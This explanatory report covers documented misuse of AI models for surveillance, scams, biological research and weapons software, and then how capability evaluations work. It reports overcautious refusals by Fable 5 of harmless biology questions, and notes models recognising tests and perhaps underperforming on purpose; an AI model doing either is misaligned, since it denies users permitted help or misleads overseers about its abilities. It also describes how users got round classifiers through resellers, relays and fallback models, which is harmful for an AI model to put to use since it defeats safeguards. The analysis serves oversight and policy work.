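Anthropic found that a single subscriber had used Claude to build Lakana 360, a surveillance system in Mali covering about 25 million SIM cards. That is roughly one for every person in the country, although some people have several and young children usually have none. SIM cards are useful for surveillance because phone companies' records can show who called whom and roughly where each phone was.

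The system was large because of the records, which Claude could not have supplied. Whoever provided them already had access to information about most of the population. Claude did the programming, which would normally take a team. Code that searches a thousand records can often be made to search millions with moderate changes, so the number of people under surveillance can grow much faster than the number of programmers.

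A banned subscriber can no longer use Claude to repair the system, add features or connect new sources of data. Any part of the system that sends requests to Claude also stops working. But the subscriber keeps the phone records and the finished code, which normally runs without the model that wrote it, and can ask another company's model to continue the work. Closing the account is therefore most useful early, when little of the code is finished.

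Claude refused explicit requests for profiling from the two Iranian units of GTG-34007, but they got software from it in a similar way. The prayer-times browser extension could collect information from everyone who installed it, which the units could then use to do the profiling themselves.

Refusing to profile people may give limited protection against surveillance if the model still helps write surveillance tools. Refusing a profile protects one person on one occasion, while a working tool can be used on new people for as long as it lasts. Banning the units' accounts wouldn't remove the extension from browsers where it is already installed. Some requests, such as those in the Chinese "stability maintenance" operations, contain enough evidence to justify refusing the programming as well.

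### Scams

OpenAI divides scams into three steps, which it calls the ping, the zing and the sting, and a model can help with each. The ping is the first contact. The zing stirs up an emotion, such as affection or fear, that makes the victim easier to manipulate, and the sting takes the money.

In February 2026, OpenAI described a scam network it called Date Bait, which targeted young men in Indonesia and very probably operated from Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write social media ads for a fake high-end dating and escort service, and aimed them at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. Men who clicked reached an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent them to Telegram, where human workers and automated software kept the conversation going. A "mentor" then pressed each man to complete a series of increasingly expensive tasks, such as buying a VIP card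 or paying a hotel deposit.

Finally, the scammers invented a large fee. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a supposed data error. That is about $1,200, although OpenAI's report gives it as $12,000, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.

The scammers ran Date Bait like a sales company, with departments for lead generation and reception. They used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to write daily reports on each victim. The reports included a "kill" value, the scammers' estimate of how much they could take in the final payment. A few users were open about what they were doing, including one who gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

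Such paperwork is much clearer evidence of fraud than a flirtatious message, but it is less reliable on how much money the network made. The scammers' messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. It thinks the targeted ads did much to bring in victims, which fits what it found about influence campaigns.

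Another network, False Witness, targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. It posed as at least six law firms that could recover the losses, and asked for fees in advance. The scammers had ChatGPT make a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association, a request that looks suspicious even without context. But they most often asked it to translate messages to and from their victims, sometimes in the style of a lawyer, a service that honest lawyers with foreign clients also need.

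### Millions of messages from invented people

GTG-15001 was the Chinese studio that ran fake dating apps and reached Claude through a reseller. Its fraud consisted of the conversations between people and invented personas. Anthropic counted over 4,700 personas, at least 25,000 people who had talked to them, and about 2.36 million messages in two weeks.

That is nearly 170,000 messages a day. Even if the personas wrote only half of them and their human partners wrote the rest, the studio needed about 84,000 replies a day. A person writing one every thirty seconds would produce 960 in eight hours, so the work would have required almost 90 people writing without a break. Fraudsters have long hired people to write such messages, but they had to find, pay and supervise those workers.

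In any one conversation, Claude would see a character description and a person chatting with that character. Many people knowingly use AI companion apps, and novelists and game designers also ask models to speak as invented people. An affectionate reply that is harmless when the reader knows it comes from an AI becomes part of a fraud if the app has told them that a real woman is writing. The model can't see what the app has told them.

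The other sign was scale. It was just as hard to tell from a single chat that thousands of other personas were using the same software, or that one persona was courting several people at once. Victims couldn't tell either, because each saw only their own conversation. Anthropic could compare conversations across accounts, although this was harder because the reseller mixed customers together.

A ban does more immediate damage to this kind of fraud than to a surveillance system, because the apps need a model for every reply. Without one, the personas stop answering until the studio finds another account, another model or human writers. The victims may not learn why, because the provider often knows them only from their messages and has no way to contact them.

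## Biological research and conventional weapons

Scientists use Claude to analyse data, plan experiments and write grant applications. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which this kind of help could have supported efforts to develop biological weapons. To Anthropic's knowledge, no company had previously published such evidence about its own platform.

The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could endanger them. It also says the cases aren't evidence that Claude is adding to an imminent biological threat. It is concerned that researchers connected with hostile states routinely get around its regional restrictions, and that some of their work could serve a weapons programme as well as medicine.

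### A platform for virologists

In May 2026, someone asked Claude for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which genetically alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. The research would increase the virus's ability to spread and evade the immune system. Such research can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous.

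Anthropic's biological classifier blocked every exchange connected with the application. The company investigated anyway, partly because the researchers planned to do the work at a military research institute, although the application suggested that they were civilians.

The investigators found that such requests usually came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a service with zero data retention, which hid what the scientists were asking.

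The platform's developers used Claude for their own work through resellers and false accounts outside the zero-retention service, which is presumably how Anthropic learned what they were building. They described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's refusals. To keep these customers happy, they built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

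Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the operator was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

The developer then changed the platform to send biology prompts to more permissive models. Before releasing the change, the developer tested it with prompts that Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if any of them reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code. The developer had described the work as a way to reduce over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests, which is also a problem for honest software companies.

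The chikungunya research also continued. Claude helped edit some of its written results, from which Anthropic infers that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal. The results mostly described the changes to the virus as losses of function, and Anthropic doesn't say whether that description was accurate or a way to avoid the classifier.

Claude probably added little to the research, because the classifier blocked the original application and Anthropic mentions only editorial help afterwards. How much help the scientists got from other models is unknown. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that Anthropic didn't name the model that received the refused requests or say whether that model answered them.

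### Weeks with a weak model, an hour with a strong one

The researcher who spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals also came from an unsupported region and connected through a rented server in the United States. The subject was at least as worrying as chikungunya. These viruses kill about half of people with confirmed infections but don't yet spread efficiently from person to person. The plan was at a very early stage, although the labels on the researcher's data suggested the group probably had samples of the virus.

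Anthropic's classifiers kept the bird flu researcher on weak models, but they didn't stop someone else from using Opus 5, a much stronger model, to write an entire grant application in about an hour. The applicant was one of more than a dozen unrelated customers who shared a reseller's account and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

The application came from a state-associated laboratory that planned to work with live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. Claude drafted the central hypothesis, the experimental design, the statistical plans and the fallback plans. The classifier allowed this because the application was explicitly about weakening a virus. Anthropic notes that the same knowledge would be equally useful for preserving or strengthening the virus's defences against the immune system.

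The bird flu researcher probably got less scientific help in several weeks than the grant applicant got in an hour, so the amount of use is a poor guide to uplift. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much uplift Claude gave the applicant, which would be hard to do. A scientist can easily spend weeks on a grant application, so Claude probably saved a lot of time, but the applicant may have been able to come up with the same ideas alone. The laboratory would still have to get the money and do the experiments.

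Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, said he saw nothing in Anthropic's examples that scientists couldn't have done without AI. He added that AI makes the methods available to more people, which increases the risk of misuse. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told The New York Times that chatbots like Claude haven't transformed the threat of biological weapons, but that models specialising in biology might. Wain-Hobson relays both remarks in *Anthropic Park 2*.

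Others worry more about people with less training. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 100 national security experts. Seventy percent thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They saw the main threat as the help AI could give to less-skilled people and states. Anthropic's cases can't confirm or refute this because everyone in them was a working scientist, so testing it would take an experiment with novices.

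### Why classifiers struggle with biology

The other two cases involved venoms and toxins, and the classifier let most of the work through. One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of toxins from venomous animals, and then a system for generating improved versions. The stated goal was to find new painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the catalogue also covered toxins that cause paralysis. The other researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme. Claude helped write the quarterly progress reports and was told to keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague.

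Anthropic says the classifier worked as intended in both cases. The company designed it to keep novices from getting information about known biological weapons, and the users in these cases were experts working on new molecules. A toxin can also be a medicine. Several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny amounts of it to treat migraines. A classifier can detect that a request is about a toxin but not how the researcher will use the answer.

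Some requests are much easier to judge. According to Wain-Hobson, Google told the BBC that someone had tried to get Gemini to provide a complete guide to making biological weapons. A classifier can block that request without knowing anything about the user. Jacob Klein of Anthropic said that his team's cases were nothing like this. He said the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, but found it concerning that a military institution was doing the research. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) quotes his remarks from The New York Times.

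A provider can avoid such judgements by blocking whole subjects, and Anthropic came close to doing this when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI na świecie nie chce mówić o katarze* (2026) reports that the model wouldn't explain mitochondria, hay fever or how mRNA vaccines work, and passed these questions to the older Opus 4.8. An Anthropic spokeswoman said the company had deliberately made the safeguards overcautious to avoid delaying the release further.

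The immunologist Derya Unutmaz called the safeguards nonsense after Fable 5 refused to list the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026). In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist argued that Anthropic makes strong claims about biological risk but has given little public evidence that its models are good at biology. The biologist feared that such claims could lead governments to impose harsh rules that delay new treatments.

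Anthropic partly concedes the point about evidence. It says that tests clearly showed its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could help an expert with dangerous research. It can't rule out that its current models could give such help, and it describes the stronger safeguards as a precaution. The biologist is right that Anthropic hasn't shown that its models are dangerous in this way. But if they are, proof might not come until somebody has used one to make a pathogen more dangerous.

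In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The model can now answer many more harmless questions, but it still won't help with dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. This restriction would probably cover all five of Anthropic's cases, and it would also cover some vaccine and antidote development.

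Anthropic's own search suggests that a broad block would stop mostly harmless research, even among the users Anthropic has most reason to suspect. It reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, though Anthropic doesn't say how many.

### Whether verified access would solve the problem

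Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through trusted access programmes, with classifiers restricting the most dangerous material. Its cases are good evidence that a classifier alone isn't enough, but weaker evidence for trusted access programmes, because none of the researchers had gone through one.

Identity checks can establish who a scientist is and where they work, but not what the research is for. Several of these researchers could probably have proved that they were real scientists, as could the researchers at Biopreparat who didn't know they were working on weapons. A government with a secret programme could also have its scientists apply through a respectable university.

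The replies to Anthropic's report show how hard it is to judge intent even with more information. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the pathogens in the report already threaten public health, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. The involvement of a military laboratory isn't either, since the American armed forces also study infectious diseases to protect their troops. Koblentz said it was impossible to determine what connection, if any, the research had to a weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to see the researchers' publications, their funding and institutions, and other evidence that the country has such a programme.

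A provider could ask scientists who apply for access about their publications, employers and sources of funding. It can check these details, and would learn much more from them than from a prompt. Evidence of a secret weapons programme is more likely to come from a government.

Koblentz and Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist, disagree about what the researchers' evasions mean. Koblentz thinks they could be a sign of secrecy, but scientists may also simply want the best tools for their careers. Another expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, said the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as their American and European colleagues. Wain-Hobson complains that people who play down the cases ignore how the researchers hid their identities and got around the safeguards. He doesn't think conscientious scientists behave that way.

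A false location is weak evidence of bad intent, because anyone in an unsupported country needs one to use Claude. Wain-Hobson's objection is more convincing about the vague progress reports, because the researcher didn't need to obscure the toxin's identity to get access. However, scientists sometimes have ordinary reasons to be secretive, such as protecting unpublished results.

Verified access also wouldn't help researchers in countries that Anthropic refuses to serve. These researchers would still have a reason to use resellers, and the platform for virologists could still send their questions to another company's model. The programme would mainly benefit scientists in supported countries whose work the classifiers now block.

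Some critics object to companies making these decisions at all. According to Wain-Hobson, the journal Science quoted the biologist Kristian Andersen as calling the work "just basic research", and its report included a worry that a company like Anthropic can shut down research it considers dangerous. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, is much more worried about the risk and credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them. But he stressed that the company had done this voluntarily, because no US policy requires companies to assess their models for biological risks of this kind. He told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks.

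### Software for weapons

Anthropic also described six cases involving conventional weapons, such as missiles and armed drones. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of the cases, people used Claude to develop the weapons or their control systems. These users already had the necessary expertise and access to hardware, and Claude did work that would otherwise have needed software engineers.

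GTG-27005 was a small team in Russia, probably freelancers, that set out to build a swarm of kamikaze drones. The team used Claude Code to write and test software that let the drones coordinate, steer towards a target and locate enemy drone operators. A small onboard language model would decide whether to attack, observe or return. The design allowed the drones to choose their own targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision.

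The team trained an image-recognition system on combat footage from Ukraine to distinguish "enemy" from "friendly" targets, and set it to recognise Russian equipment as friendly. They used a location in Ukraine's Donetsk region as the target for demonstrations. The team claimed to have funding from Russia's defence ministry and other state bodies, but Anthropic couldn't verify this.

Anthropic rates the maturity of the team's systems by Technology Readiness Levels, a nine-step scale that originated at NASA. A technology starts at the lowest level as a basic scientific idea and moves up as its makers show that it works in a laboratory, then in realistic conditions, and finally as a complete system in actual use. The scale doesn't measure how destructive a weapon is or how much of the work AI did. Parts of the same weapon can be at different levels. For example, a guidance program may work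 well in simulation before anyone has built the missile.

Beyond writing code, the drone team loaded software onto real circuit boards, set up small onboard computers and connected them to a simulation. This kind of test, called hardware-in-the-loop, shows whether the software runs on actual electronics, with a simulator replacing the flight. It can't show how a drone performs in wind, under jamming or with a damaged camera, and Anthropic doesn't report that the team flew one.

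The rocket builders in northern Yemen field-tested a guided rocket, which is a later stage of development than simulation. The test apparently failed, and within hours they returned to Claude to ask what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever put a working weapon into service.

Dual use is a problem in this field too. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the drone team, which used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Civilian drones also need software that keeps them stable and recognises objects, but the team's instructions about detonation and human targets left much less doubt about the purpose. Anthropic has recently introduced classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives, but gives no figures on how well they distinguish weapons work from civilian work.

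### Targets in Taiwan

GTG-17002, a user in China, built software for planning attacks on air defences. Armed forces often try to disable an opponent's radars and missile batteries early in an air campaign so their own aircraft can operate more safely. One way is to jam the radars with radio signals, a form of electronic warfare.

The user worked with Claude through 12 versions of the software, which had about 16 modules. The software calculated what an opponent's radars could detect and how well jamming would work against them. It then ranked the targets by value and vulnerability, recommended which to suppress first, and assigned jamming flights to them over a campaign of several days. The user also had it model American Patriot and THAAD air-defence systems.

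Partway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early-warning radar, missile batteries and major air bases. Anthropic found links to Chinese research institutions, including the military's Academy of Military Sciences, and believes the user was a defence researcher.

The target list makes the software's purpose fairly clear, but it doesn't prove there was a plan to attack. Military researchers routinely simulate wars that their governments may never fight. The software's results would depend on how accurately the user had described the radars and missiles, and much of that information is secret. Anthropic doesn't report that the Chinese military used the software or that anyone checked its calculations against real equipment.

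Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the user. But the user had also connected the software to another model running on an internal network, and may be able to continue the work with it.

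## Testing whether a model could help an attacker

It is hard to judge after cases like these how much the model added to what the attacker could have done without it. Testing a model before release makes this easier, because testers choose the task and can have other people attempt it without the model. Providers and governments use such tests, called capability evaluations, to measure what harmful work a model could do or assist if it did not refuse.

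### From a feared attack to a test

Testers start from a harm they want to prevent, such as a gang shutting down a hospital's computers, and work out what usually stops people from causing it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, recommends in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that companies describe each scenario in detail, including the attacker, the flaws they exploit, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. The aim is to find the bottlenecks, the steps where most attackers fail or need a rare specialist. A model that helps find unknown software flaws might remove a bottleneck, because few people can do that work, but help with phishing emails wouldn't remove one for a gang that already writes good ones.

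Testers can't have a model attack a real hospital or let volunteers make a dangerous virus, so they use stand-ins that require similar skills, such as a simulated company network or a harmless virus. The cheapest stand-in is a written exam. Models do very well on biology exams, but an exam can't show whether a person with the model's answers could carry out an experiment.

Testers also switch off some or all of the safeguards, because a model that declined every question would score zero without showing what an attacker could get from it with a good jailbreak. Another reason is that the model could be stolen. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, may be able to remove its safeguards altogether.

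Finally, the company compares the results with a threshold set in advance. A model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards before release. Google also sets alert thresholds, which should warn it before a model reaches the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical one, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms and policies. An alert doesn't oblige Google to add safeguards. If Google concludes that the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead. That makes sense when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also lets Google change the threshold after a model has passed it.

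### Where the thresholds lie

The three companies draw their lines in different places. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Company | Threshold | What a model at this level could do | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High (cyber) | Produce working exploits for unknown flaws, or help with stealthy break-ins at companies | GPT-6 Astra is above it |
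| OpenAI | Critical (cyber) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step | GPT-6 Astra meets it |
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Claude Opus 5.5 meets it |
| Anthropic | CB-2 | Take the place of world-leading specialists in developing new ones | Claude Opus 5.5 does not meet it |
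| Google | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with major cyberattacks enough to add severe harm | Not ruled out for Gemini 4 Argon |
| Google | CBRN uplift level 1 | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm | Not ruled out for Gemini 4 Argon, for biological information |

The description of OpenAI's High level comes from Particle News' *OpenAI flags rising cyber risk in next models*. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. By the model's release on 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra meets the Critical threshold (*Safety overview*, 2026).

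*OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that the ruling led OpenAI to isolate the model more strictly, encrypt its checkpoints (saved copies of the model) to protect them from theft, and monitor how it uses tools. OpenAI also blocks some functions for customers, including writing exploits. It plans to extend advanced cyber work from its first testers to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

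Anthropic has no equivalent threshold for cyberattacks. Its thresholds are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists what the company tests under that policy, which is chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment. Anthropic still restricts cyber work, but it decides how strictly without a threshold in the policy. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with two levels of safeguards, and Fable, the version for general use, can't perform certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

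Anthropic has also changed CB-2, its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. CB-2 used to describe a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert support. Version 3.3 of the policy requires a model that could do the work of world-leading specialists from start to finish, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it seems to raise the threshold. A model could help a moderately resourced team a great deal and still fall below the new threshold because it is far from able to replace a world-leading specialist.

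Google's assessment of Argon is the most hedged of the three. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the company as saying it "cannot rule out" that the model, without its safeguards, is approaching the two critical levels. Google has still added safeguards and is releasing the model in phases. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), selected cyber defenders and Google's own teams get a version without cyber restrictions first, and paying customers get a restricted one later.

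"Cannot rule out" partly reflects the limits of the tests. A company can show that a model is below a threshold if the model fails at something an attacker would need. Once the model passes every such test, the company has to run harder ones or rely on judgement. *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, notes that many of the concrete tests had become too easy for the model. Anthropic still concluded that catastrophic risks were low, but this required judgement calls. By then, its policy had shifted from yes-or-no thresholds towards overall assessments of risk.

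Under its framework, Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, but it may consider which other models are already available when deciding whether to release its own. If a competitor's model is as capable and has few safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release adds little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, since an attacker can use the competitor's model instead. But if every company reasons this way, they can all lower their safeguards to match those of the least careful company.

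About two weeks after Argon became widely available, Google announced its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that Carbon scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws, while Astra scored 42.4%. The article describes the same safeguards as Argon's and doesn't mention a new ruling on whether Carbon reaches a threshold. Carbon's higher score isn't enough to place it at OpenAI's Critical level, because neither company bases a ruling on one test score. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra got a perfect score on another test, ExploitBench. That result is even less useful for comparison, because a stronger model could not score higher.

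### Attacks on a simulated network

A cyber range is a simulated network where people or models can practise attacks without hurting anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses one called The Last Ones. It imitates a company's network, and an attacker needs 32 steps to go from first exploring the network to fully controlling it. AISI estimates that a person would take 20 hours to complete them.

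In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The average matters because the number of complete takeovers doesn't reflect partial progress. A model that got stuck at step 31 every time would have no takeovers, but someone with modest skills might be able to finish the attack.

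AISI then tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of progress because each version had only ten attempts. If the two versions had been equally good and the nine successes had been split between them at random, the later one would have come out at least this far ahead nearly one time in five. The result on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence because no model had completed that range before.

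Even a 30% success rate would be useful to an attacker who can keep trying, because three independent attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, however, the first failed attempt might alert someone, who would then change the passwords or disconnect the machine.

AISI's ranges have no active defenders or security monitoring, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, and a model is not penalized for setting off alerts. CyberScoop quotes AISI's conclusion that it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. The result is better evidence about weakly defended systems, which many real attackers look for.

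Results like these go out of date quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that faster trend. This could be a new trend or a single jump, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Either way, if a company sets its alert threshold close to its critical one, the next model may cross both.

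### 153 beginners in a laboratory

A cyber range can test a model alone because the whole attack takes place on computers. A biological weapon has to be made by hand, so a realistic test needs people and a laboratory. *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a July 2025 comparison of seven AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, lists only one trial with human participants, run by Anthropic. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and one group could use a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The trial did not test laboratory work, which is harder to organise than a planning exercise but is where a beginner is most likely to fail.

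That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger trial with real laboratory work, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

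The participants had to learn to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus. Together these three core tasks imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus in the trial was a harmless one used in gene therapy. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

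In the model group, 4 of 77 participants (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The models' apparent disadvantage is a difference of one person. Two more successes in the model group would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above the internet group's.

The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of participants would succeed without the models and 40.4% with them, or about 14 people against 31. The trial would probably have detected a gap that large. But the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, and the whole trial produced only nine successes. The success rate in the model group was 0.79 times the rate in the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models cutting beginners' chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

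Hong and colleagues also calculated the trial's statistical power, meaning how often such a trial would detect a real effect. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have detected it only about 36% of the time. It would have missed even a tripling about one time in four. The trial's failure to find a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

To get more out of the data, the researchers later combined the results of all five tasks in the trial. The other two were measuring small amounts of liquid accurately and measuring RNA. People succeeded at individual tasks much more often than at the full sequence. With a model, 53 of 77 people grew cells to the required standard, compared with 42 of 76 without one.

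The combined analysis assumes that the models' effect varies from task to task around a common average. Each task's result therefore also tells the researchers something about the others, and a task that hardly anyone completed borrows information from one that many did. The analysis also allows for differences in skill between participants. It estimates that a model would multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence.)

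If 20 out of 100 beginners would manage some task with the internet alone, then by this estimate about 28 would manage it with a model, with an interval of 15 to 52. According to the analysis, the probability that the models help at all is about 85%.

That is better evidence than comparing four people with five, but the researchers devised the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the result depends on the tasks being similar enough to combine. The result also describes a single task, so it doesn't show that beginners with a model would complete a whole project 1.4 times as often.

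Other results point towards a modest benefit. People with models finished the cell-growing task about six days earlier, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The step count is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent. Someone who never starts a task can't reach any of its later steps either.

The models were least reliable when the work required exact answers. They often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and beginners had trouble noticing the errors. Over the weeks, participants in the model group lost some faith in the models, while those in the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells is a better way to learn the skill than reading instructions.

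Beginners gained much more on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study describes beginners with access as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. In the same study, the models made no clear difference on a test that asked for long answers about virology.

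The laboratory trial can't show what current models would do, because the models it used are all more than a year old. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case for the most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and advised on its design, although the researchers say funders had no authority over it.

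The trial was easier than a real project because participants got a working laboratory and all the materials, but harder because they could not study at home or ask an expert. The results also give no evidence about trained scientists like those in Anthropic's biological cases.

### Persuading people in conversation

Persuasion is easier to test safely because researchers can measure people's opinions before and after a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems competed with ordinary people, professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament.

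The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even though the experts could choose their issues, research them in advance, practise for hours and win bonuses of £1,000. In a follow-up, the experts trained against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at important moments, but they still lost.

Humans and the AI performed equally well only when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length. This suggests that the AI's main advantage was how much information it could produce quickly. A propagandist who can send long replies to a willing reader would have this advantage. The advantage would probably shrink in a chat where long messages look odd, such as on a dating app.

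Participants had agreed to read what the AI wrote, whereas most influence campaigns struggle to find an audience. Scammers have less trouble because their victims are already talking to them.

An AI could also beat a debating champion while persuading few people. If the AI changed the minds of three people in a hundred and the debater changed two, the AI would win. Google's threshold for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory, requires a model to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations and to cause severe harm as a result. Comparing an AI with a debater is not enough to determine whether it meets that threshold.

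### Why a low score is hard to trust

A model that fails to complete a cyber range may lack the ability, or the testers may not have tried hard enough to bring it out. Google acknowledges in its framework that other people may put much more effort into getting dangerous work out of a model than the company puts into testing it. Google therefore tries to run its tests with extra tools and computing power. But it has to finish them before the release date, while the Chinese-speaking group GTG-10007 could leave its agents searching for flaws for a month.

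Human trials face the same difficulty. Participants in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using models, and two in five people in the model group never uploaded a picture to ask what was wrong with their experiment. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more effort alone may not have helped. Better technique might have helped, and a determined person has time to develop it.

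Attackers can also combine models, as CyberCartel did with Grok, Claude and Kimi. A company that tests its own model by itself could place it below a threshold that the combination would cross. Google's framework considers other companies' models, but as a possible reason to think its own model adds little risk. The laboratory trial was more realistic on this point because participants could use several companies' models at once.

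Newer models may recognise a test and might deliberately perform badly on it, which would look just like a lack of ability. Mowshowitz reports that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models did, with mixed evidence on how much this affected the results. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on deliberate underperformance in its chemical and biological tests. The problem mostly makes reassuringly low scores less reliable, since a model can't pass a well-designed test without having the skill.

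### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models, including by attacking them, and to document the results. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons. They must also publish summaries of their assessments when they release a new model. Companies still choose most of the tests and set their own thresholds, and neither law generally requires an independent audit before release.

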